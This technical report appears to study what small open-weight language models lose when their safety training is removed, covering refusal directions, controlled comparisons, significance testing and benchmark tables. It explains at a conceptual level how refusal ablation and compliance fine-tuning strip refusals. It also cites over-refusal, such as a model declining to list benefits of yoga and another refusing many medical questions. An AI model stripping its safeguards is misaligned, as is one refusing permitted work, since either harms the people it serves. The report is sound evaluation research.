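# Measuring what small language models lose when their safety training is removed

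## What safety removal changes in a model and what can be lost

An open-weight language model is one whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machine. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people can modify such models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly.

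One common modification stops a model from refusing requests. People who publish the modified models tend to advertise them as the original minus the refusals. Fafuła (2026) set out to test this description in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*. Its accuracy depends on whether the modified model still gets facts right, solves problems, signals its own limits, and writes coherent prose as well as the original.

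### How a model learns to refuse, and how people undo it

To build a chat model, developers first train a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The network can then continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Some of this training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Afterwards the model will, for example, explain how to get wine out of a carpet but refuse to write a phishing email.

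A *safety refusal* occurs when a model declines a request because it seems harmful. A model may also decline because it does not know the answer or because the question is unclear, which is called *abstention*. The two can look similar, and both may open with an apology. Both depend on the same weights as grammar, arithmetic and factual knowledge, rather than on a separate filter, so removing safety refusals might also disturb other behavior.

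*Safety removal* means any lasting change to the weights that someone makes to stop a model refusing. A jailbreak doesn't count, because it works through the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The released chat model is the *original model*, and the same model after safety removal is the *edited model*. There are two broad ways to remove safety training. One is to train the model further on examples of compliance until its tendency to refuse fades. The other is to find the internal signal that leads to refusals and edit the weights directly so that the model no longer produces it.

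Further training is the older way to remove safety training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) treated it as well known that training on malicious examples undoes safety training, and noted that even harmless training data can weaken it. A company that retrains a model for customer service may therefore remove some of its refusals by accident, and the same measurements apply in that case.

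### The refusal direction

The direct edit grew out of research into how models work inside. As a model reads a prompt, each stage of the network produces a list of numbers for each position in the text. These lists are the model's internal activity. In Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each list has 2,560 numbers and can be treated as a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions.

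Arditi and colleagues averaged models' internal activity as they read harmful instructions, then subtracted the average for harmless ones. They called the difference the *refusal direction*, and found one in each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers erased activity along this direction, the models refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google said it could not list three benefits of yoga because yoga can be dangerous.

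The erasure can also be made permanent by editing the model's weights, which is called *refusal ablation* and widely known as abliteration. It is not entirely clear what this edit removes. Arditi and colleagues said that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it might actually represent "harm" or "danger". If so, an edited model has lost some of its ability to recognize danger. Asked about mixing cleaning products, it could leave out a warning that the original model would have included in its answer.

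### A picture in two dimensions

If a model's activity had two dimensions instead of thousands, we could plot it at any moment as a dot on a sheet of paper. The refusal direction would be the horizontal axis, with dots far to the right leading to refusals. Refusal ablation sets every dot's horizontal coordinate to zero and leaves its height unchanged, so all the dots move onto one vertical line. Dots for harmful and harmless requests that differed only in horizontal position now coincide, and the model treats them alike.

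Suppose the dot's position on the same sheet also shows whether the name in a question is unfamiliar, and that an unfamiliar name moves the dot along a second arrow. If this arrow points straight up, ablation leaves it unchanged. If it slants to the right, ablation removes the horizontal part and leaves only the vertical part. The share of the arrow's length that survives is √(1 − *c*²), where *c* is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles. Ablation cannot remove the part of a rightward movement that means "refuse" and keep the part that means "unfamiliar name", because they are the same movement on the sheet.

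In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are usually almost perpendicular. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared random directions in Qwen3-4B with the ones they were studying and found cosines of about 0 ± 0.02. This is probably the best reason to expect refusal ablation to do little other damage, because most of what a model encodes should be almost perpendicular to any single direction. But training does not arrange directions at random, and two signals that both lead to "I can't answer that" are good candidates for sharing one. Several groups have now measured whether they do.

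Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set had one prompt about something invented, one about something real but sensitive, and a near-identical version of each that a model should answer. In models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the directions for "I don't know" and "I won't" had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79. Itai and colleagues also used matched prompts but found a cosine of only 0.19 in Qwen3-4B. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond a model's abilities, and found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6.

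| Pair of directions | Cosine | Length left if one is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| A random direction and an abstention direction (Itai and colleagues) | about 0 | about 100% |
| Unknown facts and safety, Qwen3-4B (Itai and colleagues) | 0.19 | 98% |
| Typical pair among 11 kinds of refusal (Joad and colleagues) | 0.4 to 0.6 | 92% to 80% |
| Unknown facts and safety, 7B to 9B models (Son and colleagues) | 0.70 to 0.79 | 71% to 61% |

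The last column is calculated from the formula. The gap between 0.19 and 0.79 is large, and the two studies differ in their models, their prompts and what they report. Son and colleagues give the value at the depth in the network where the two arrows agree most, so their figure is a maximum. Itai and colleagues compare each arrow at the depth where it had the most effect. Even 0.19 is far more than chance would produce, so the I-don't-know and I-won't signals overlap in both studies, but how much they overlap is unsettled.

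Surviving length also predicts behaviour imperfectly, because later stages of the network may rely mostly on the part that was removed. When Joad and colleagues deleted the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but a refusal rate of roughly 30 to 50 percent remained for requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities. Some of that behaviour must therefore depend on components outside the safety direction.

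An edit can also remove the wrong thing because the refusal direction, a difference between two averages, picks up anything else that differs between the two sets of prompts. Itai and colleagues make this point about earlier work, which took its harmful instructions from one collection and its harmless ones from another. If one collection is wordier or favours particular topics, the direction partly reflects wordiness or those topics, and ablation removes some of them too.

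Removing safety training can also improve some abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted a concept in a model's internal activity and checked whether the model could detect it. Suppressing the refusal direction improved detection in all five models tested, by 15 to 58 percentage points at each model's best setting. Deleting a random direction of matched strength mostly gave no improvement. Whatever the explanation, the refusal direction in particular was tied to an ability unrelated to harmful requests.

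Further training is harder to describe simply, because it changes many weights at once in directions nobody chose. The same underlying problem applies, since training against one behaviour can change another that relies on the same parts of the model. The training examples can also introduce new habits and errors.

### Five kinds of loss

"The model got worse" can mean at least five different things, and they call for different tests.

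Safety removal may *erase* knowledge, so that a fact is no longer there to recover. For example, a model that used to name Canberra as the capital of Australia now answers Sydney however the question is worded, and also picks Sydney from a list.

A model may also keep knowledge but not express it. For example, when a user mentions that cracking their knuckles will give them arthritis, the edited model might agree and offer sympathy, yet still pick the true statement when shown it beside the false one. Multiple-choice questions alone would show no damage, while free answers alone would wrongly suggest that the model had forgotten the fact.

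A model with *abstention lost* answers questions it used to decline. For example, when asked what time a village bakery opens on Sundays, the original model says it has no way of knowing, but the edited model says half past seven. A *hallucination* is a fluent statement of something false or invented, like this one. Itai and colleagues deliberately produced one in Qwen3-4B by asking who played Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. The model did not recall any such character at first, but it named an actress who does not exist after they pushed its activity against the safety direction.

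Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found the same pattern on a larger scale in Qwen3-1.7B. Pushing against a refusal direction turned most "I don't know" answers into invented ones, while correct answers stayed correct. Neither experiment fully tests safety removal, because both used a temporary push, which can overshoot, whereas ablation stops at zero. Kazei also derived the direction from factual questions instead of harmful requests. Still, the experiments show that a model can lose its tendency to decline questions it can't answer without losing the facts it knows. The initial strength of that tendency depends on the model's training. Kazei notes that Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently but incorrectly, and that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar.

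Removing safety training may change a model's confidence even when its answers stay the same. Given a description of a garden tree, the original model might say it is probably a maple, and the edited model might say it is certainly one. If both are right equally often, the edited model's *calibration*, the agreement between how sure it is and how often it is right, has changed. Fafuła had original and edited models predict whether Polish shares would rise or fall, a task that none of the original models refused. After refusal ablation, a Gemma model's average stated confidence fell by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a Qwen model's rose by 0.109. These models have 26 and 30 billion parameters, so the results show that confidence can shift in either direction, but not how large the shifts are in small models.

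Lastly, the model's text may degrade. For example, a letter to a landlord might start well, then repeat its second paragraph three times and end in stray symbols. Severe degradation is the easiest loss to notice, but mild cases, such as a letter that drifts from the broken boiler to tenancy law in general, are harder to spot.

A single wrong answer often fits several of these descriptions. If an edited model gives the wrong year for a treaty, it may have lost the year, it may still store the year but fail to produce it, or it may never have learned the year and now guess instead of answering "I don't know."

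### Why small models matter

In this report, a small model is one with up to about 10 billion parameters. Much safety removal is done on models of this size. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and found 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models as of 9 September 2025, with about 43 million recorded downloads. The most common size by far was 8.1 billion parameters. Weights of that size take up about 16 gigabytes and fit on a mid-range consumer graphics card, and compressed versions can run on a phone. No provider can see how people use these copies or correct them if they prove unreliable.

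The number of distinct edited models must be well below the total of 8,608 repositories. Sokhansanj identified repositories by keywords, including "roleplay", which does not always mean that someone removed safety training. Many repositories also hold repackaged or compressed copies, and a single account hosted 1,593 of them. Download counts do not measure how many people used the models.

A small model also has more to lose from weaker abstention because it can answer fewer factual questions correctly. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B before any intervention, and the model answered 235 correctly, declined 147 and got 402 wrong.

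### Two claims to test

The first claim is that a model whose safety training has been removed stops refusing but otherwise performs about as well as the original. The best-known evidence comes from Arditi and colleagues, who compared original and edited models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). For the largest model in each of five families, scores changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 percentage points, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with popular wrong answers, consistently fell. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports the same pattern, with changes of at most one point on three general benchmarks and a drop of 7.1 points on TruthfulQA.

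Sokhansanj goes further and concludes that removing safeguards need not reduce capability. His measurements only weakly support this. He gave 20 modified models 50 unsafe prompts and found that 2.6 percent of the responses were nonsensical and 0.6 percent were errors, while the unmodified models produced neither. These results provide some evidence about degraded text but very little about knowledge, abstention or confidence.

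The second claim is that small models lose more from the same change. This could be true even if the average loss is small, and the usual evidence that little is lost does not do much to rule it out, because it comes mostly from larger models. Four of the five models behind the headline figures from Arditi and colleagues have between 34 and 72 billion parameters. The smallest model that Sokhansanj tested has about 14 billion, although the size people most often publish is 8.1 billion. Joad and colleagues, who worked with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, suggest that models above 70 billion may have richer or more redundant circuitry that separates different kinds of refusal, but they did not test any.

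## How to set up a fair comparison with the original model

Two models can score differently for many reasons besides the removal of safety training. Suppose someone downloads an edited model in compressed form and measures 61 percent on a set of science questions, while the developer reported 65 percent for the original. The four-point drop may come from the edit, but it could also come from the compression, the wording of the prompt, or the script that extracted the answers from the text. A developer's published score is therefore a poor baseline. A fair test runs both models on the same questions with the same compression, software and settings, so that the edit to the weights is the only difference.

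### Matching the two models

A fair comparison uses the exact *checkpoint*, or saved version of the weights, that somebody edited. Developers often release several versions under similar names, and comparing the edited model with the wrong one would also measure whatever the developer changed between releases. Fafuła took both originals from their developers' official releases and computed a hash of every weight file, configuration file, tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) and prompt template in all four models. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. An edited model's weights should differ from the original's, but an unexpected difference anywhere else needs an explanation.

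In a fair comparison, both models also run in the same numerical format. Computers round the numbers inside a model, and two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, round them differently. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters in both formats on the same hardware, and between 49 and 100 percent of prompts produced different text. The difference in rounding usually doesn't change which token a model picks, but it can when two candidates are nearly tied, and the rest of the text then follows from a different token. On Qwen2.5-3B, 19 percent of arithmetic word problems switched between right and wrong. The switches go both ways, so the overall score may barely change, but comparing individual answers would show many differences that removing the safety training didn't cause.

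Compression, also called quantization, stores the weights with even fewer digits and can also lower the score. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with compressed versions of itself on about 25,000 questions. Storing the weights in 4 bits changed the result on 12.6 percent of the questions and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. This drop is larger than any change on general benchmarks that Arditi and colleagues reported for refusal ablation. If people will use the edited model in compressed form, the tester should compress the original too, with the same program and settings.

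Fafuła's pilot compared an original model with an edited one after different programs had compressed them. It seemed to show that refusal ablation removes doubt, since the edited model's low-confidence answers disappeared. But when a pilot model answered the same question five times, its verdicts disagreed in 45 percent of cases. Fafuła then started again with uncompressed files, and the verdicts disagreed in only 5 to 9 percent. The edited Gemma model now gave more low-confidence answers than its original, although both edited models still used fewer words of uncertainty. The pilot pair had other flaws, including a prompt template that someone had patched by hand, so it's unclear how much of the false result came from compression alone.

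The *chat template* is the pattern of markers that a program adds around a user's message to show the model where each turn begins and ends. It comes as a separate file with the weights. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that using the template instead of plain text lowered accuracy on all six models tested, typically by a substantial amount. People nearly always chat with a model through a template, so it makes sense to test with one, and both models need the same one.

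A template also caused the second contamination that Fafuła caught. The edited Gemma model came with an older template file than the original, and this older template mishandled the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The edited model received those instructions inside brackets and quotation marks, with codes in place of line breaks. It still produced answers, which would not have revealed the problem. Fafuła found it by comparing the prompts token by token, then discarded the whole run and repeated it with the original's template. The edited Qwen model's template file also differed from the original's, but the difference was harmless, and the token counts matched in all 1,080 cases. A tester should therefore compare the exact text that reaches each model, not just the template files.

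*Decoding* is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. With greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token. Otherwise it draws tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, used greedy decoding to compare edited models with their originals, whereas Fafuła drew five answers to each question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under study. He suggests averaging several answers instead. In his worked example, four answers per question halve the variance of the score. Greedy decoding takes less compute, but its results can still vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy scores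 in BF16 shifted with the type and number of graphics cards and with how many prompts the program handled at once.

Both models should also have the same limit on answer length, and it should be high. If an edited model has become wordier, a low limit may cut it off before it reaches its conclusion, and the test will then count a change in style as a loss of reasoning.

The last piece is the *parser*, the script that extracts an answer from the text. Parsers fail more often than people assume. Kübler and colleagues had to drop a set of hard mathematics problems for a 70-billion-parameter model because a parsing mismatch gave even the unmodified model a score close to zero. A common shortcut for multiple-choice tests takes the first A, B, C or D that appears as the answer. Applied literally, this rule would record C whenever a model opens with "Certainly". Safety removal is meant to change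 how a model opens some of its answers, so a tester should compare a few dozen raw answers from each model with what the parser extracted.

A fair comparison also includes a check that the edited model has lost its refusals. Fafuła gave each model six sensitive prompts, only to make sure that nobody had mislabelled the files. Young found that one of his 42 edited models still refused 90 percent of harmful prompts, slightly more than its original did. A perfect score for retained knowledge in such a model would be little evidence of what removing refusals does to knowledge.

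### Fixing the questions and running both models

The tester should choose the questions before seeing any results, because it is easy to find some benchmark on which an edited model happens to do well. Young gave every model the same random subsets of questions, including 1,000 from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 500 arithmetic word problems.

A tester can save time by leaving out questions on which the original model's result never changes. Kübler and colleagues had an unmodified 8-billion-parameter model answer all 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro ten times with a little randomness, and the result stayed the same on 5,604 of them. Leaving those out nearly halves the work, and the remaining questions still included 86 percent of the changes caused by 4-bit compression. This shortcut is riskier for safety removal. Compression acts somewhat like noise and mostly affects answers that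 were already shaky, but removing safety training could in principle erase a fact that the original model got right every time. A tester who leaves out the stable questions could miss that loss.

It helps to run the original model twice before testing the edited one. When Kübler and colleagues did this with the same command, 1.3 percent of results changed. Switching to different software or hardware, which in theory should make no difference, changed up to 2.8 percent. Any comparison between the original and edited models has to take this variation into account. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, as a standard part of its method. The tester should then save every answer from both models, because the statistics below can't be calculated from the two overall scores alone.

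### The random-direction control

A matched comparison measures how much an edited model lost, but not why. Refusal ablation might damage knowledge because the refusal direction also carries some knowledge, or because deleting any direction from a model's weights does a little harm. To separate these effects, researchers make a third model by deleting a random direction in the same way. If the third model loses as much as the edited model, the loss probably doesn't depend on which direction was deleted. If the edited model loses more, the excess is specific to the refusal direction.

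Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, used this control on six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each version 1,000 MMLU questions.

| Model | Original score | Change with refusal direction deleted | Change with random direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | +0.5 points | +0.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | +0.7 points | +0.3 points |
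| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2% | +0.1 points | +0.2 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8% | +0.4 points | −0.6 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4% | −0.2 points | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7% | −2.1 points | +0.1 points |

Refusal ablation changed no score by more than 2.1 percentage points. Qwen3-32B dropped by that much, from 74.7 to 72.6 percent. (The paper gives this as 2.1 percent of the original score, but it is 2.8 percent.) The drop stands out because deleting a random direction never changed a score by more than 0.6 points. The two models with 8 billion parameters, the smallest of these six, scored slightly higher after refusal ablation.

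The control was more revealing on the study's main question, whether a model can recognize that someone else wrote the opening of its previous answer. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much more often a model said it had meant an answer when the answer was wholly its own. In Llama-3.1-8B this gap was 27.6 points, and refusal ablation reduced it to about zero. Deleting random directions also cut the gap, to 10.9 points on average, and in Qwen3-14B it closed the gap as completely as refusal ablation did. Much of the effect evidently came from disturbing the model at all, though without the control the whole ability would have seemed to depend on the refusal direction. In the Llama model, the gap ranged from 6.0 to 15.8 points across ten random directions, so a single random direction is a weak control.

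The control is also rather lenient. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to most of what a model encodes, so deleting it may remove very little, whereas activity varies a lot along the refusal direction by construction. A stricter control would delete an unrelated direction that carries as much activity. For safety removal by further training, the closest equivalent is a copy of the original trained for as long on ordinary examples, though that copy may also lose some refusals. If someone only needs to know whether an edited model is reliable, comparing it with the original is enough, whatever caused the loss.

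### Telling a loss from chance

Qwen3-32B's lower score after editing may not mean that the model got worse. A score on 1,000 questions is an estimate of how the model would do on all questions of that kind, and a different 1,000 would have given a slightly different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which comes to 1.37 percentage points for the original model and 1.41 for the edited one.

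If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(1.37² + 1.41²), or about 1.97 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.8. The data are therefore consistent with either a serious loss or no loss.

The two models' scores are not independent, because both models answered the same questions. Most questions are easy for both or hard for both, so they don't show what the edit changed. McNemar's test, proposed by the statistician Quinn McNemar in 1947, uses only the questions on which the two sets of results differ. Kübler and colleagues recommend it for comparing a model with an altered version of itself, and Young also uses it.

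Take an invented case in which both models answer 1,000 questions. The original gets 750 right and the edited model 730. Of the questions that the original got right, the edited model gets 60 wrong, and of those that the original got wrong, it gets 40 right. If the edit had no overall effect on accuracy, each of these 100 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The question is then how often 100 tosses come out at least as lopsided as 60 to 40. McNemar's formula divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum:

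(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0

This corresponds to a *p*-value of 0.046, which is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if nothing had changed. An exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.057. Both values are borderline evidence of a loss. An unpaired comparison of the same two scores gives 0.31 because it treats them as independent, even though the models agreed on 900 of the questions.

The same two-point drop can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many answers changed.

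| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop in score | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 2.0 points | about 0.002 |
| 60 | 40 | 2.0 points | about 0.05 |
| 210 | 190 | 2.0 points | about 0.3 |

In Qwen3-32B, 21 more questions went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. That drop is significant at the usual 5 percent level if roughly 100 questions or fewer changed in total, but not if 300 did. The total can't be worked out from the two models' scores, so anyone who publishes a comparison should report how many answers changed in each direction. Even a significant result would deserve some caution, because testing six models makes it more likely that at least one will show a large drop by chance. Young applies a standard correction when he runs many tests at once.

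Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of the test, which detects only losses and halves the *p*-value when the score drops. It is more sensitive to losses, but removing safety training can also improve a score, so the two-sided version is the safer default unless the tester decided beforehand that only losses matter.

A small test will miss many real losses, so a difference that is not significant is weak evidence that nothing was lost, though people often rely on it. If removing safety training changes 10 percent of answers and the true loss is two points, the formula that Kübler and colleagues give implies that a one-sided test on 1,000 questions would miss the loss about 36 percent of the time. It would miss a one-point loss about 74 percent of the time. A better approach is to decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then check whether the confidence interval rules it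 out. In the two-point example, the interval runs from almost no loss to a loss of 4.0 points. That is enough for someone who could accept a loss of up to five points, but someone whose limit is three points would need more questions.

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent, but often they are not. A benchmark may include several questions about one passage or the same question in several languages. Miller shows that on one reading test the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. Fafuła collected 21,600 decisions about shares, but they covered only 18 weeks. Whatever moved the market in a given week affected all of that week's decisions, so he treated the week as the independent unit.

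The calculation also covers only the edited model tested. Young repeated ten of his edits on models of 4 and 7 billion parameters, changing little except the random seed (the number that fixes the computer's random choices). The share of harmful prompts that the model still refused changed by a median of 9.4 points. Knowledge may well vary less than refusals, but a good result for one edited model doesn't prove that another made the same way will do as well.

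### When the original refuses to answer

Refusals complicate the scoring, because most benchmarks count a question as wrong if the model doesn't answer it. Removing the safety training turns those refusals into answers, some of which will be right, so the score can rise even though the model has learned nothing.

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) show in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* how much refusals can lower a benchmark score. They did not study safety removal, but the model they tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, refused 17.4 percent of the questions in a medical licensing benchmark. It scored 79.7 percent with refusals counted as errors and 96.6 percent on the questions it answered. The refused questions were not especially hard, since 83 percent of all the questions the model missed were ones that three other models all answered correctly.

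The same accounting can hide a loss, as in this invented example. The original model refuses 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 720 of the other 900 right. The edited model answers all 1,000. It gets 690 of the same 900 right, 30 fewer than the original, but it also gets 60 of the 100 refused questions right.

| Scoring rule | Original | Edited | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as errors | 72.0% | 75.0% | +3.0 points |
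| Each model scored on what it answered | 80.0% | 75.0% | −5.0 points |
| Only the 900 questions that both answered | 80.0% | 76.7% | −3.3 points |

The edited model's score rises under the usual rule. Scoring each model only on the questions it answered exaggerates the loss, because only the edited model answered the 100 extra questions, which are harder in this example. The last row gives the fair comparison. The usual rule makes sense in other settings. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts refusals as errors so that no model can raise its score by declining difficult questions. For an edited model, the simplest solution is to report right, wrong and declined answers separately, which also exposes lucky guesses. If a model used to say "I don't know" to 100 four-option questions and now guesses, it will get about 25 right and 75 wrong, which raises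 its score on a 1,000-question test by 2.5 percentage points.

Separate counts depend on recognizing refusals, which is harder than it looks. Many scripts search for phrases such as "I cannot". Young compared such a search with a model trained to judge refusals. The two methods agreed on average across his edited models, but their results for individual models differed by a mean of 7 points, in either direction. They also agreed less about the edited models' answers than about the originals'. Judge models make mistakes too. For *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people checked 500 answers that a judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27 percent contained a real answer. Someone should therefore read a sample of the supposed refusals from both models.

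The format of a test affects how often a model refuses. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that models refuse multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge less often when they have to reply with a letter. Some tests read only the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D, so they can't record refusals at all. Because the same model can show many refusals in one format and none in another, testing the original and edited models in different formats would spoil the comparison.

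When models answer freely, a question that the original refuses has no baseline. If an edited model gets 60 percent of such questions right, we can't tell whether the original would have scored 60 percent or 80 percent had it answered. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *The Jailbreak Tax* by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and using the scores from before this training as the baseline. Fafuła's share predictions avoid the problem because the original models never declined to make one. A task that the original never refuses is much easier to set up and suits most tests of knowledge and reasoning, but it doesn't show how accurate an edited model is on the sensitive questions its original would have declined, which are often the reason people wanted an edited model.

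## Testing technical knowledge and reasoning

Some benchmarks give a point for a single correct letter, while others require a page of correct working. An edit that slightly disturbs a model can therefore leave one score unchanged and lower another by a lot, so the measured loss depends partly on the choice of test.

### What each test can detect

| Test | What the model has to do | Score from pure guessing |
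|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Pick one of four options in 57 subjects | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | Pick one of up to ten options, usually after some working | about 10% |
| GSM8K | Solve an arithmetic word problem in two to eight steps | about 0% |
| HumanEval, MBPP | Write a short program that passes automatic checks | about 0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Pick one of four options in graduate-level science | 25% |
| AIME 2025 | Solve one of 30 competition mathematics problems | about 0% |

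MMLU mostly tests recall, and an edit can weaken a model's recall of a fact without changing its answer. Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 60 percent as the capital of Australia and splits the rest among three other cities. If an edit lowers that to 45 percent and Canberra still ranks first, the score doesn't change. Guessing also hides some lost facts. If an edit erases 4 facts in every 100, the model will guess about one of them correctly, so its score drops by about 3 points instead of 4.

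Arithmetic leaves less room for error. Suppose a trader sells 12 boxes of 8 pencils at 50 cents a pencil and pays 20 dollars for the stall. To find the profit, a model multiplies 12 by 8, multiplies the result by 0.50 and subtracts 20. If it writes 98 instead of 96 in the first step, its answer will be wrong even if it does the other steps correctly.

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it solves a problem of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99 percent per step, it solves 92 percent of eight-step problems. At 97 percent per step, it solves 78 percent, so a loss of two points per step becomes a loss of 14 points in the score. The actual loss is somewhat smaller, because models sometimes correct their mistakes.

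Code is similarly fragile, since one wrong variable name can make a whole program fail. The hardest tests have a different limitation, because a model that scores low before the edit can't drop much further. A small chat model that solves two of the 30 AIME problems can lose only those two, even if the edit ruins its mathematical ability.

### Scores of small models before and after refusal ablation

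*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) reports one of the largest measured losses in a small model. Young later wrote *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*. The earlier study covers 16 models of about 7 to 14 billion parameters, but only three have benchmark scores from before and after the edit. He edited each of the three in three different ways and ran every version with its weights compressed to 8 bits. Besides MMLU and GSM8K, he used HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The table gives the smallest and largest change among the three edits of each model, in percentage points.

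| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | −0.49 to −0.01 | −4.47 to −0.23 | −0.22 to +0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.76 to −0.28 | −0.91 to −0.15 | −0.16 to +0.08 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −1.56 to −0.03 | −18.81 to +1.51 | −1.54 to −0.16 |

One edit of Yi-1.5-9B lowered its GSM8K score from 70.89 to 52.08 percent, a drop of about ten standard errors, which is too large to be chance. The same edited model lost only 1.56 points on MMLU and 1.54 on HellaSwag. Each of these losses is still more than two and a half standard errors, so the edit probably did a little damage to the model's abilities in general and much more to its arithmetic. DeepSeek-7B's 4.47-point loss on GSM8K is less certain. It is a little over two standard errors, and one such result among nine GSM8K comparisons could easily be chance.

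Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share some circuitry. Even if they do, an edit can avoid a large loss, since the other two edits of Yi-1.5-9B changed its GSM8K score by −0.38 and +1.51 points. But those two edits may have removed fewer refusals. Young counted remaining refusals only for the kind of edit that caused the large loss, after which Yi still refused 25 of 100 harmful prompts. Young also reports no benchmark scores for Qwen2.5-7B and StableLM-2-12B, the two models whose next-token predictions moved furthest from the original's, and so may have missed other large losses.

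In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) benchmarked an edited Qwen2.5-7B and three other models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether a model without refusals could criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, and ran standard tests to check for side effects. All the tests in the next table except MMLU are shortened versions with about 100 questions each.

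| Model | MMLU | GSM8K, shortened | ARC, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.0 | −3.0 | +0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −1.1 | +1.2 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −3.6 | −9.2 | −5.9 |

The two Llama-based models lost almost nothing on MMLU, while Qwen2.5-7B did worse on all three tests. Its 3.6-point drop on MMLU is convincing because the full benchmark has about 14,000 questions. Its 9.2-point drop in arithmetic is weaker evidence because, with about 100 questions, it is around one and a half standard errors. The evidence would be stronger if the individual answers showed that nearly all the changes went in the same direction.

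In his 2026 study, Young edited the same Qwen2.5-7B model in five ways and found much smaller changes. The study covers 42 edited models made from ten originals, eight with 22 to 32 billion parameters and two small ones. He tested every model on the MMLU-Pro and GSM8K questions, the full HumanEval and MBPP coding tests, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. These are the results for the two small models, with the smallest and largest change among five edits of each.

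| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, original score | Change | Qwen3.5-4B, original score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 59.5% | −1.7 to +1.0 | 70.6% | −1.9 to −0.2 |
| GSM8K | 85.8% | −1.8 to +1.0 | 91.8% | −1.6 to +0.8 |
| IFEval | 71.2% | −0.9 to +1.5 | 82.3% | −3.0 to +0.2 |
| HumanEval | 84.8% | −1.2 to +2.4 | 79.9% | −0.6 to +3.0 |
| MBPP | 63.2% | 0.0 to +1.6 | 62.6% | −1.4 to −0.8 |
| Mean of the five | 72.9% | −0.3 to +0.9 | 77.4% | −1.6 to +0.1 |

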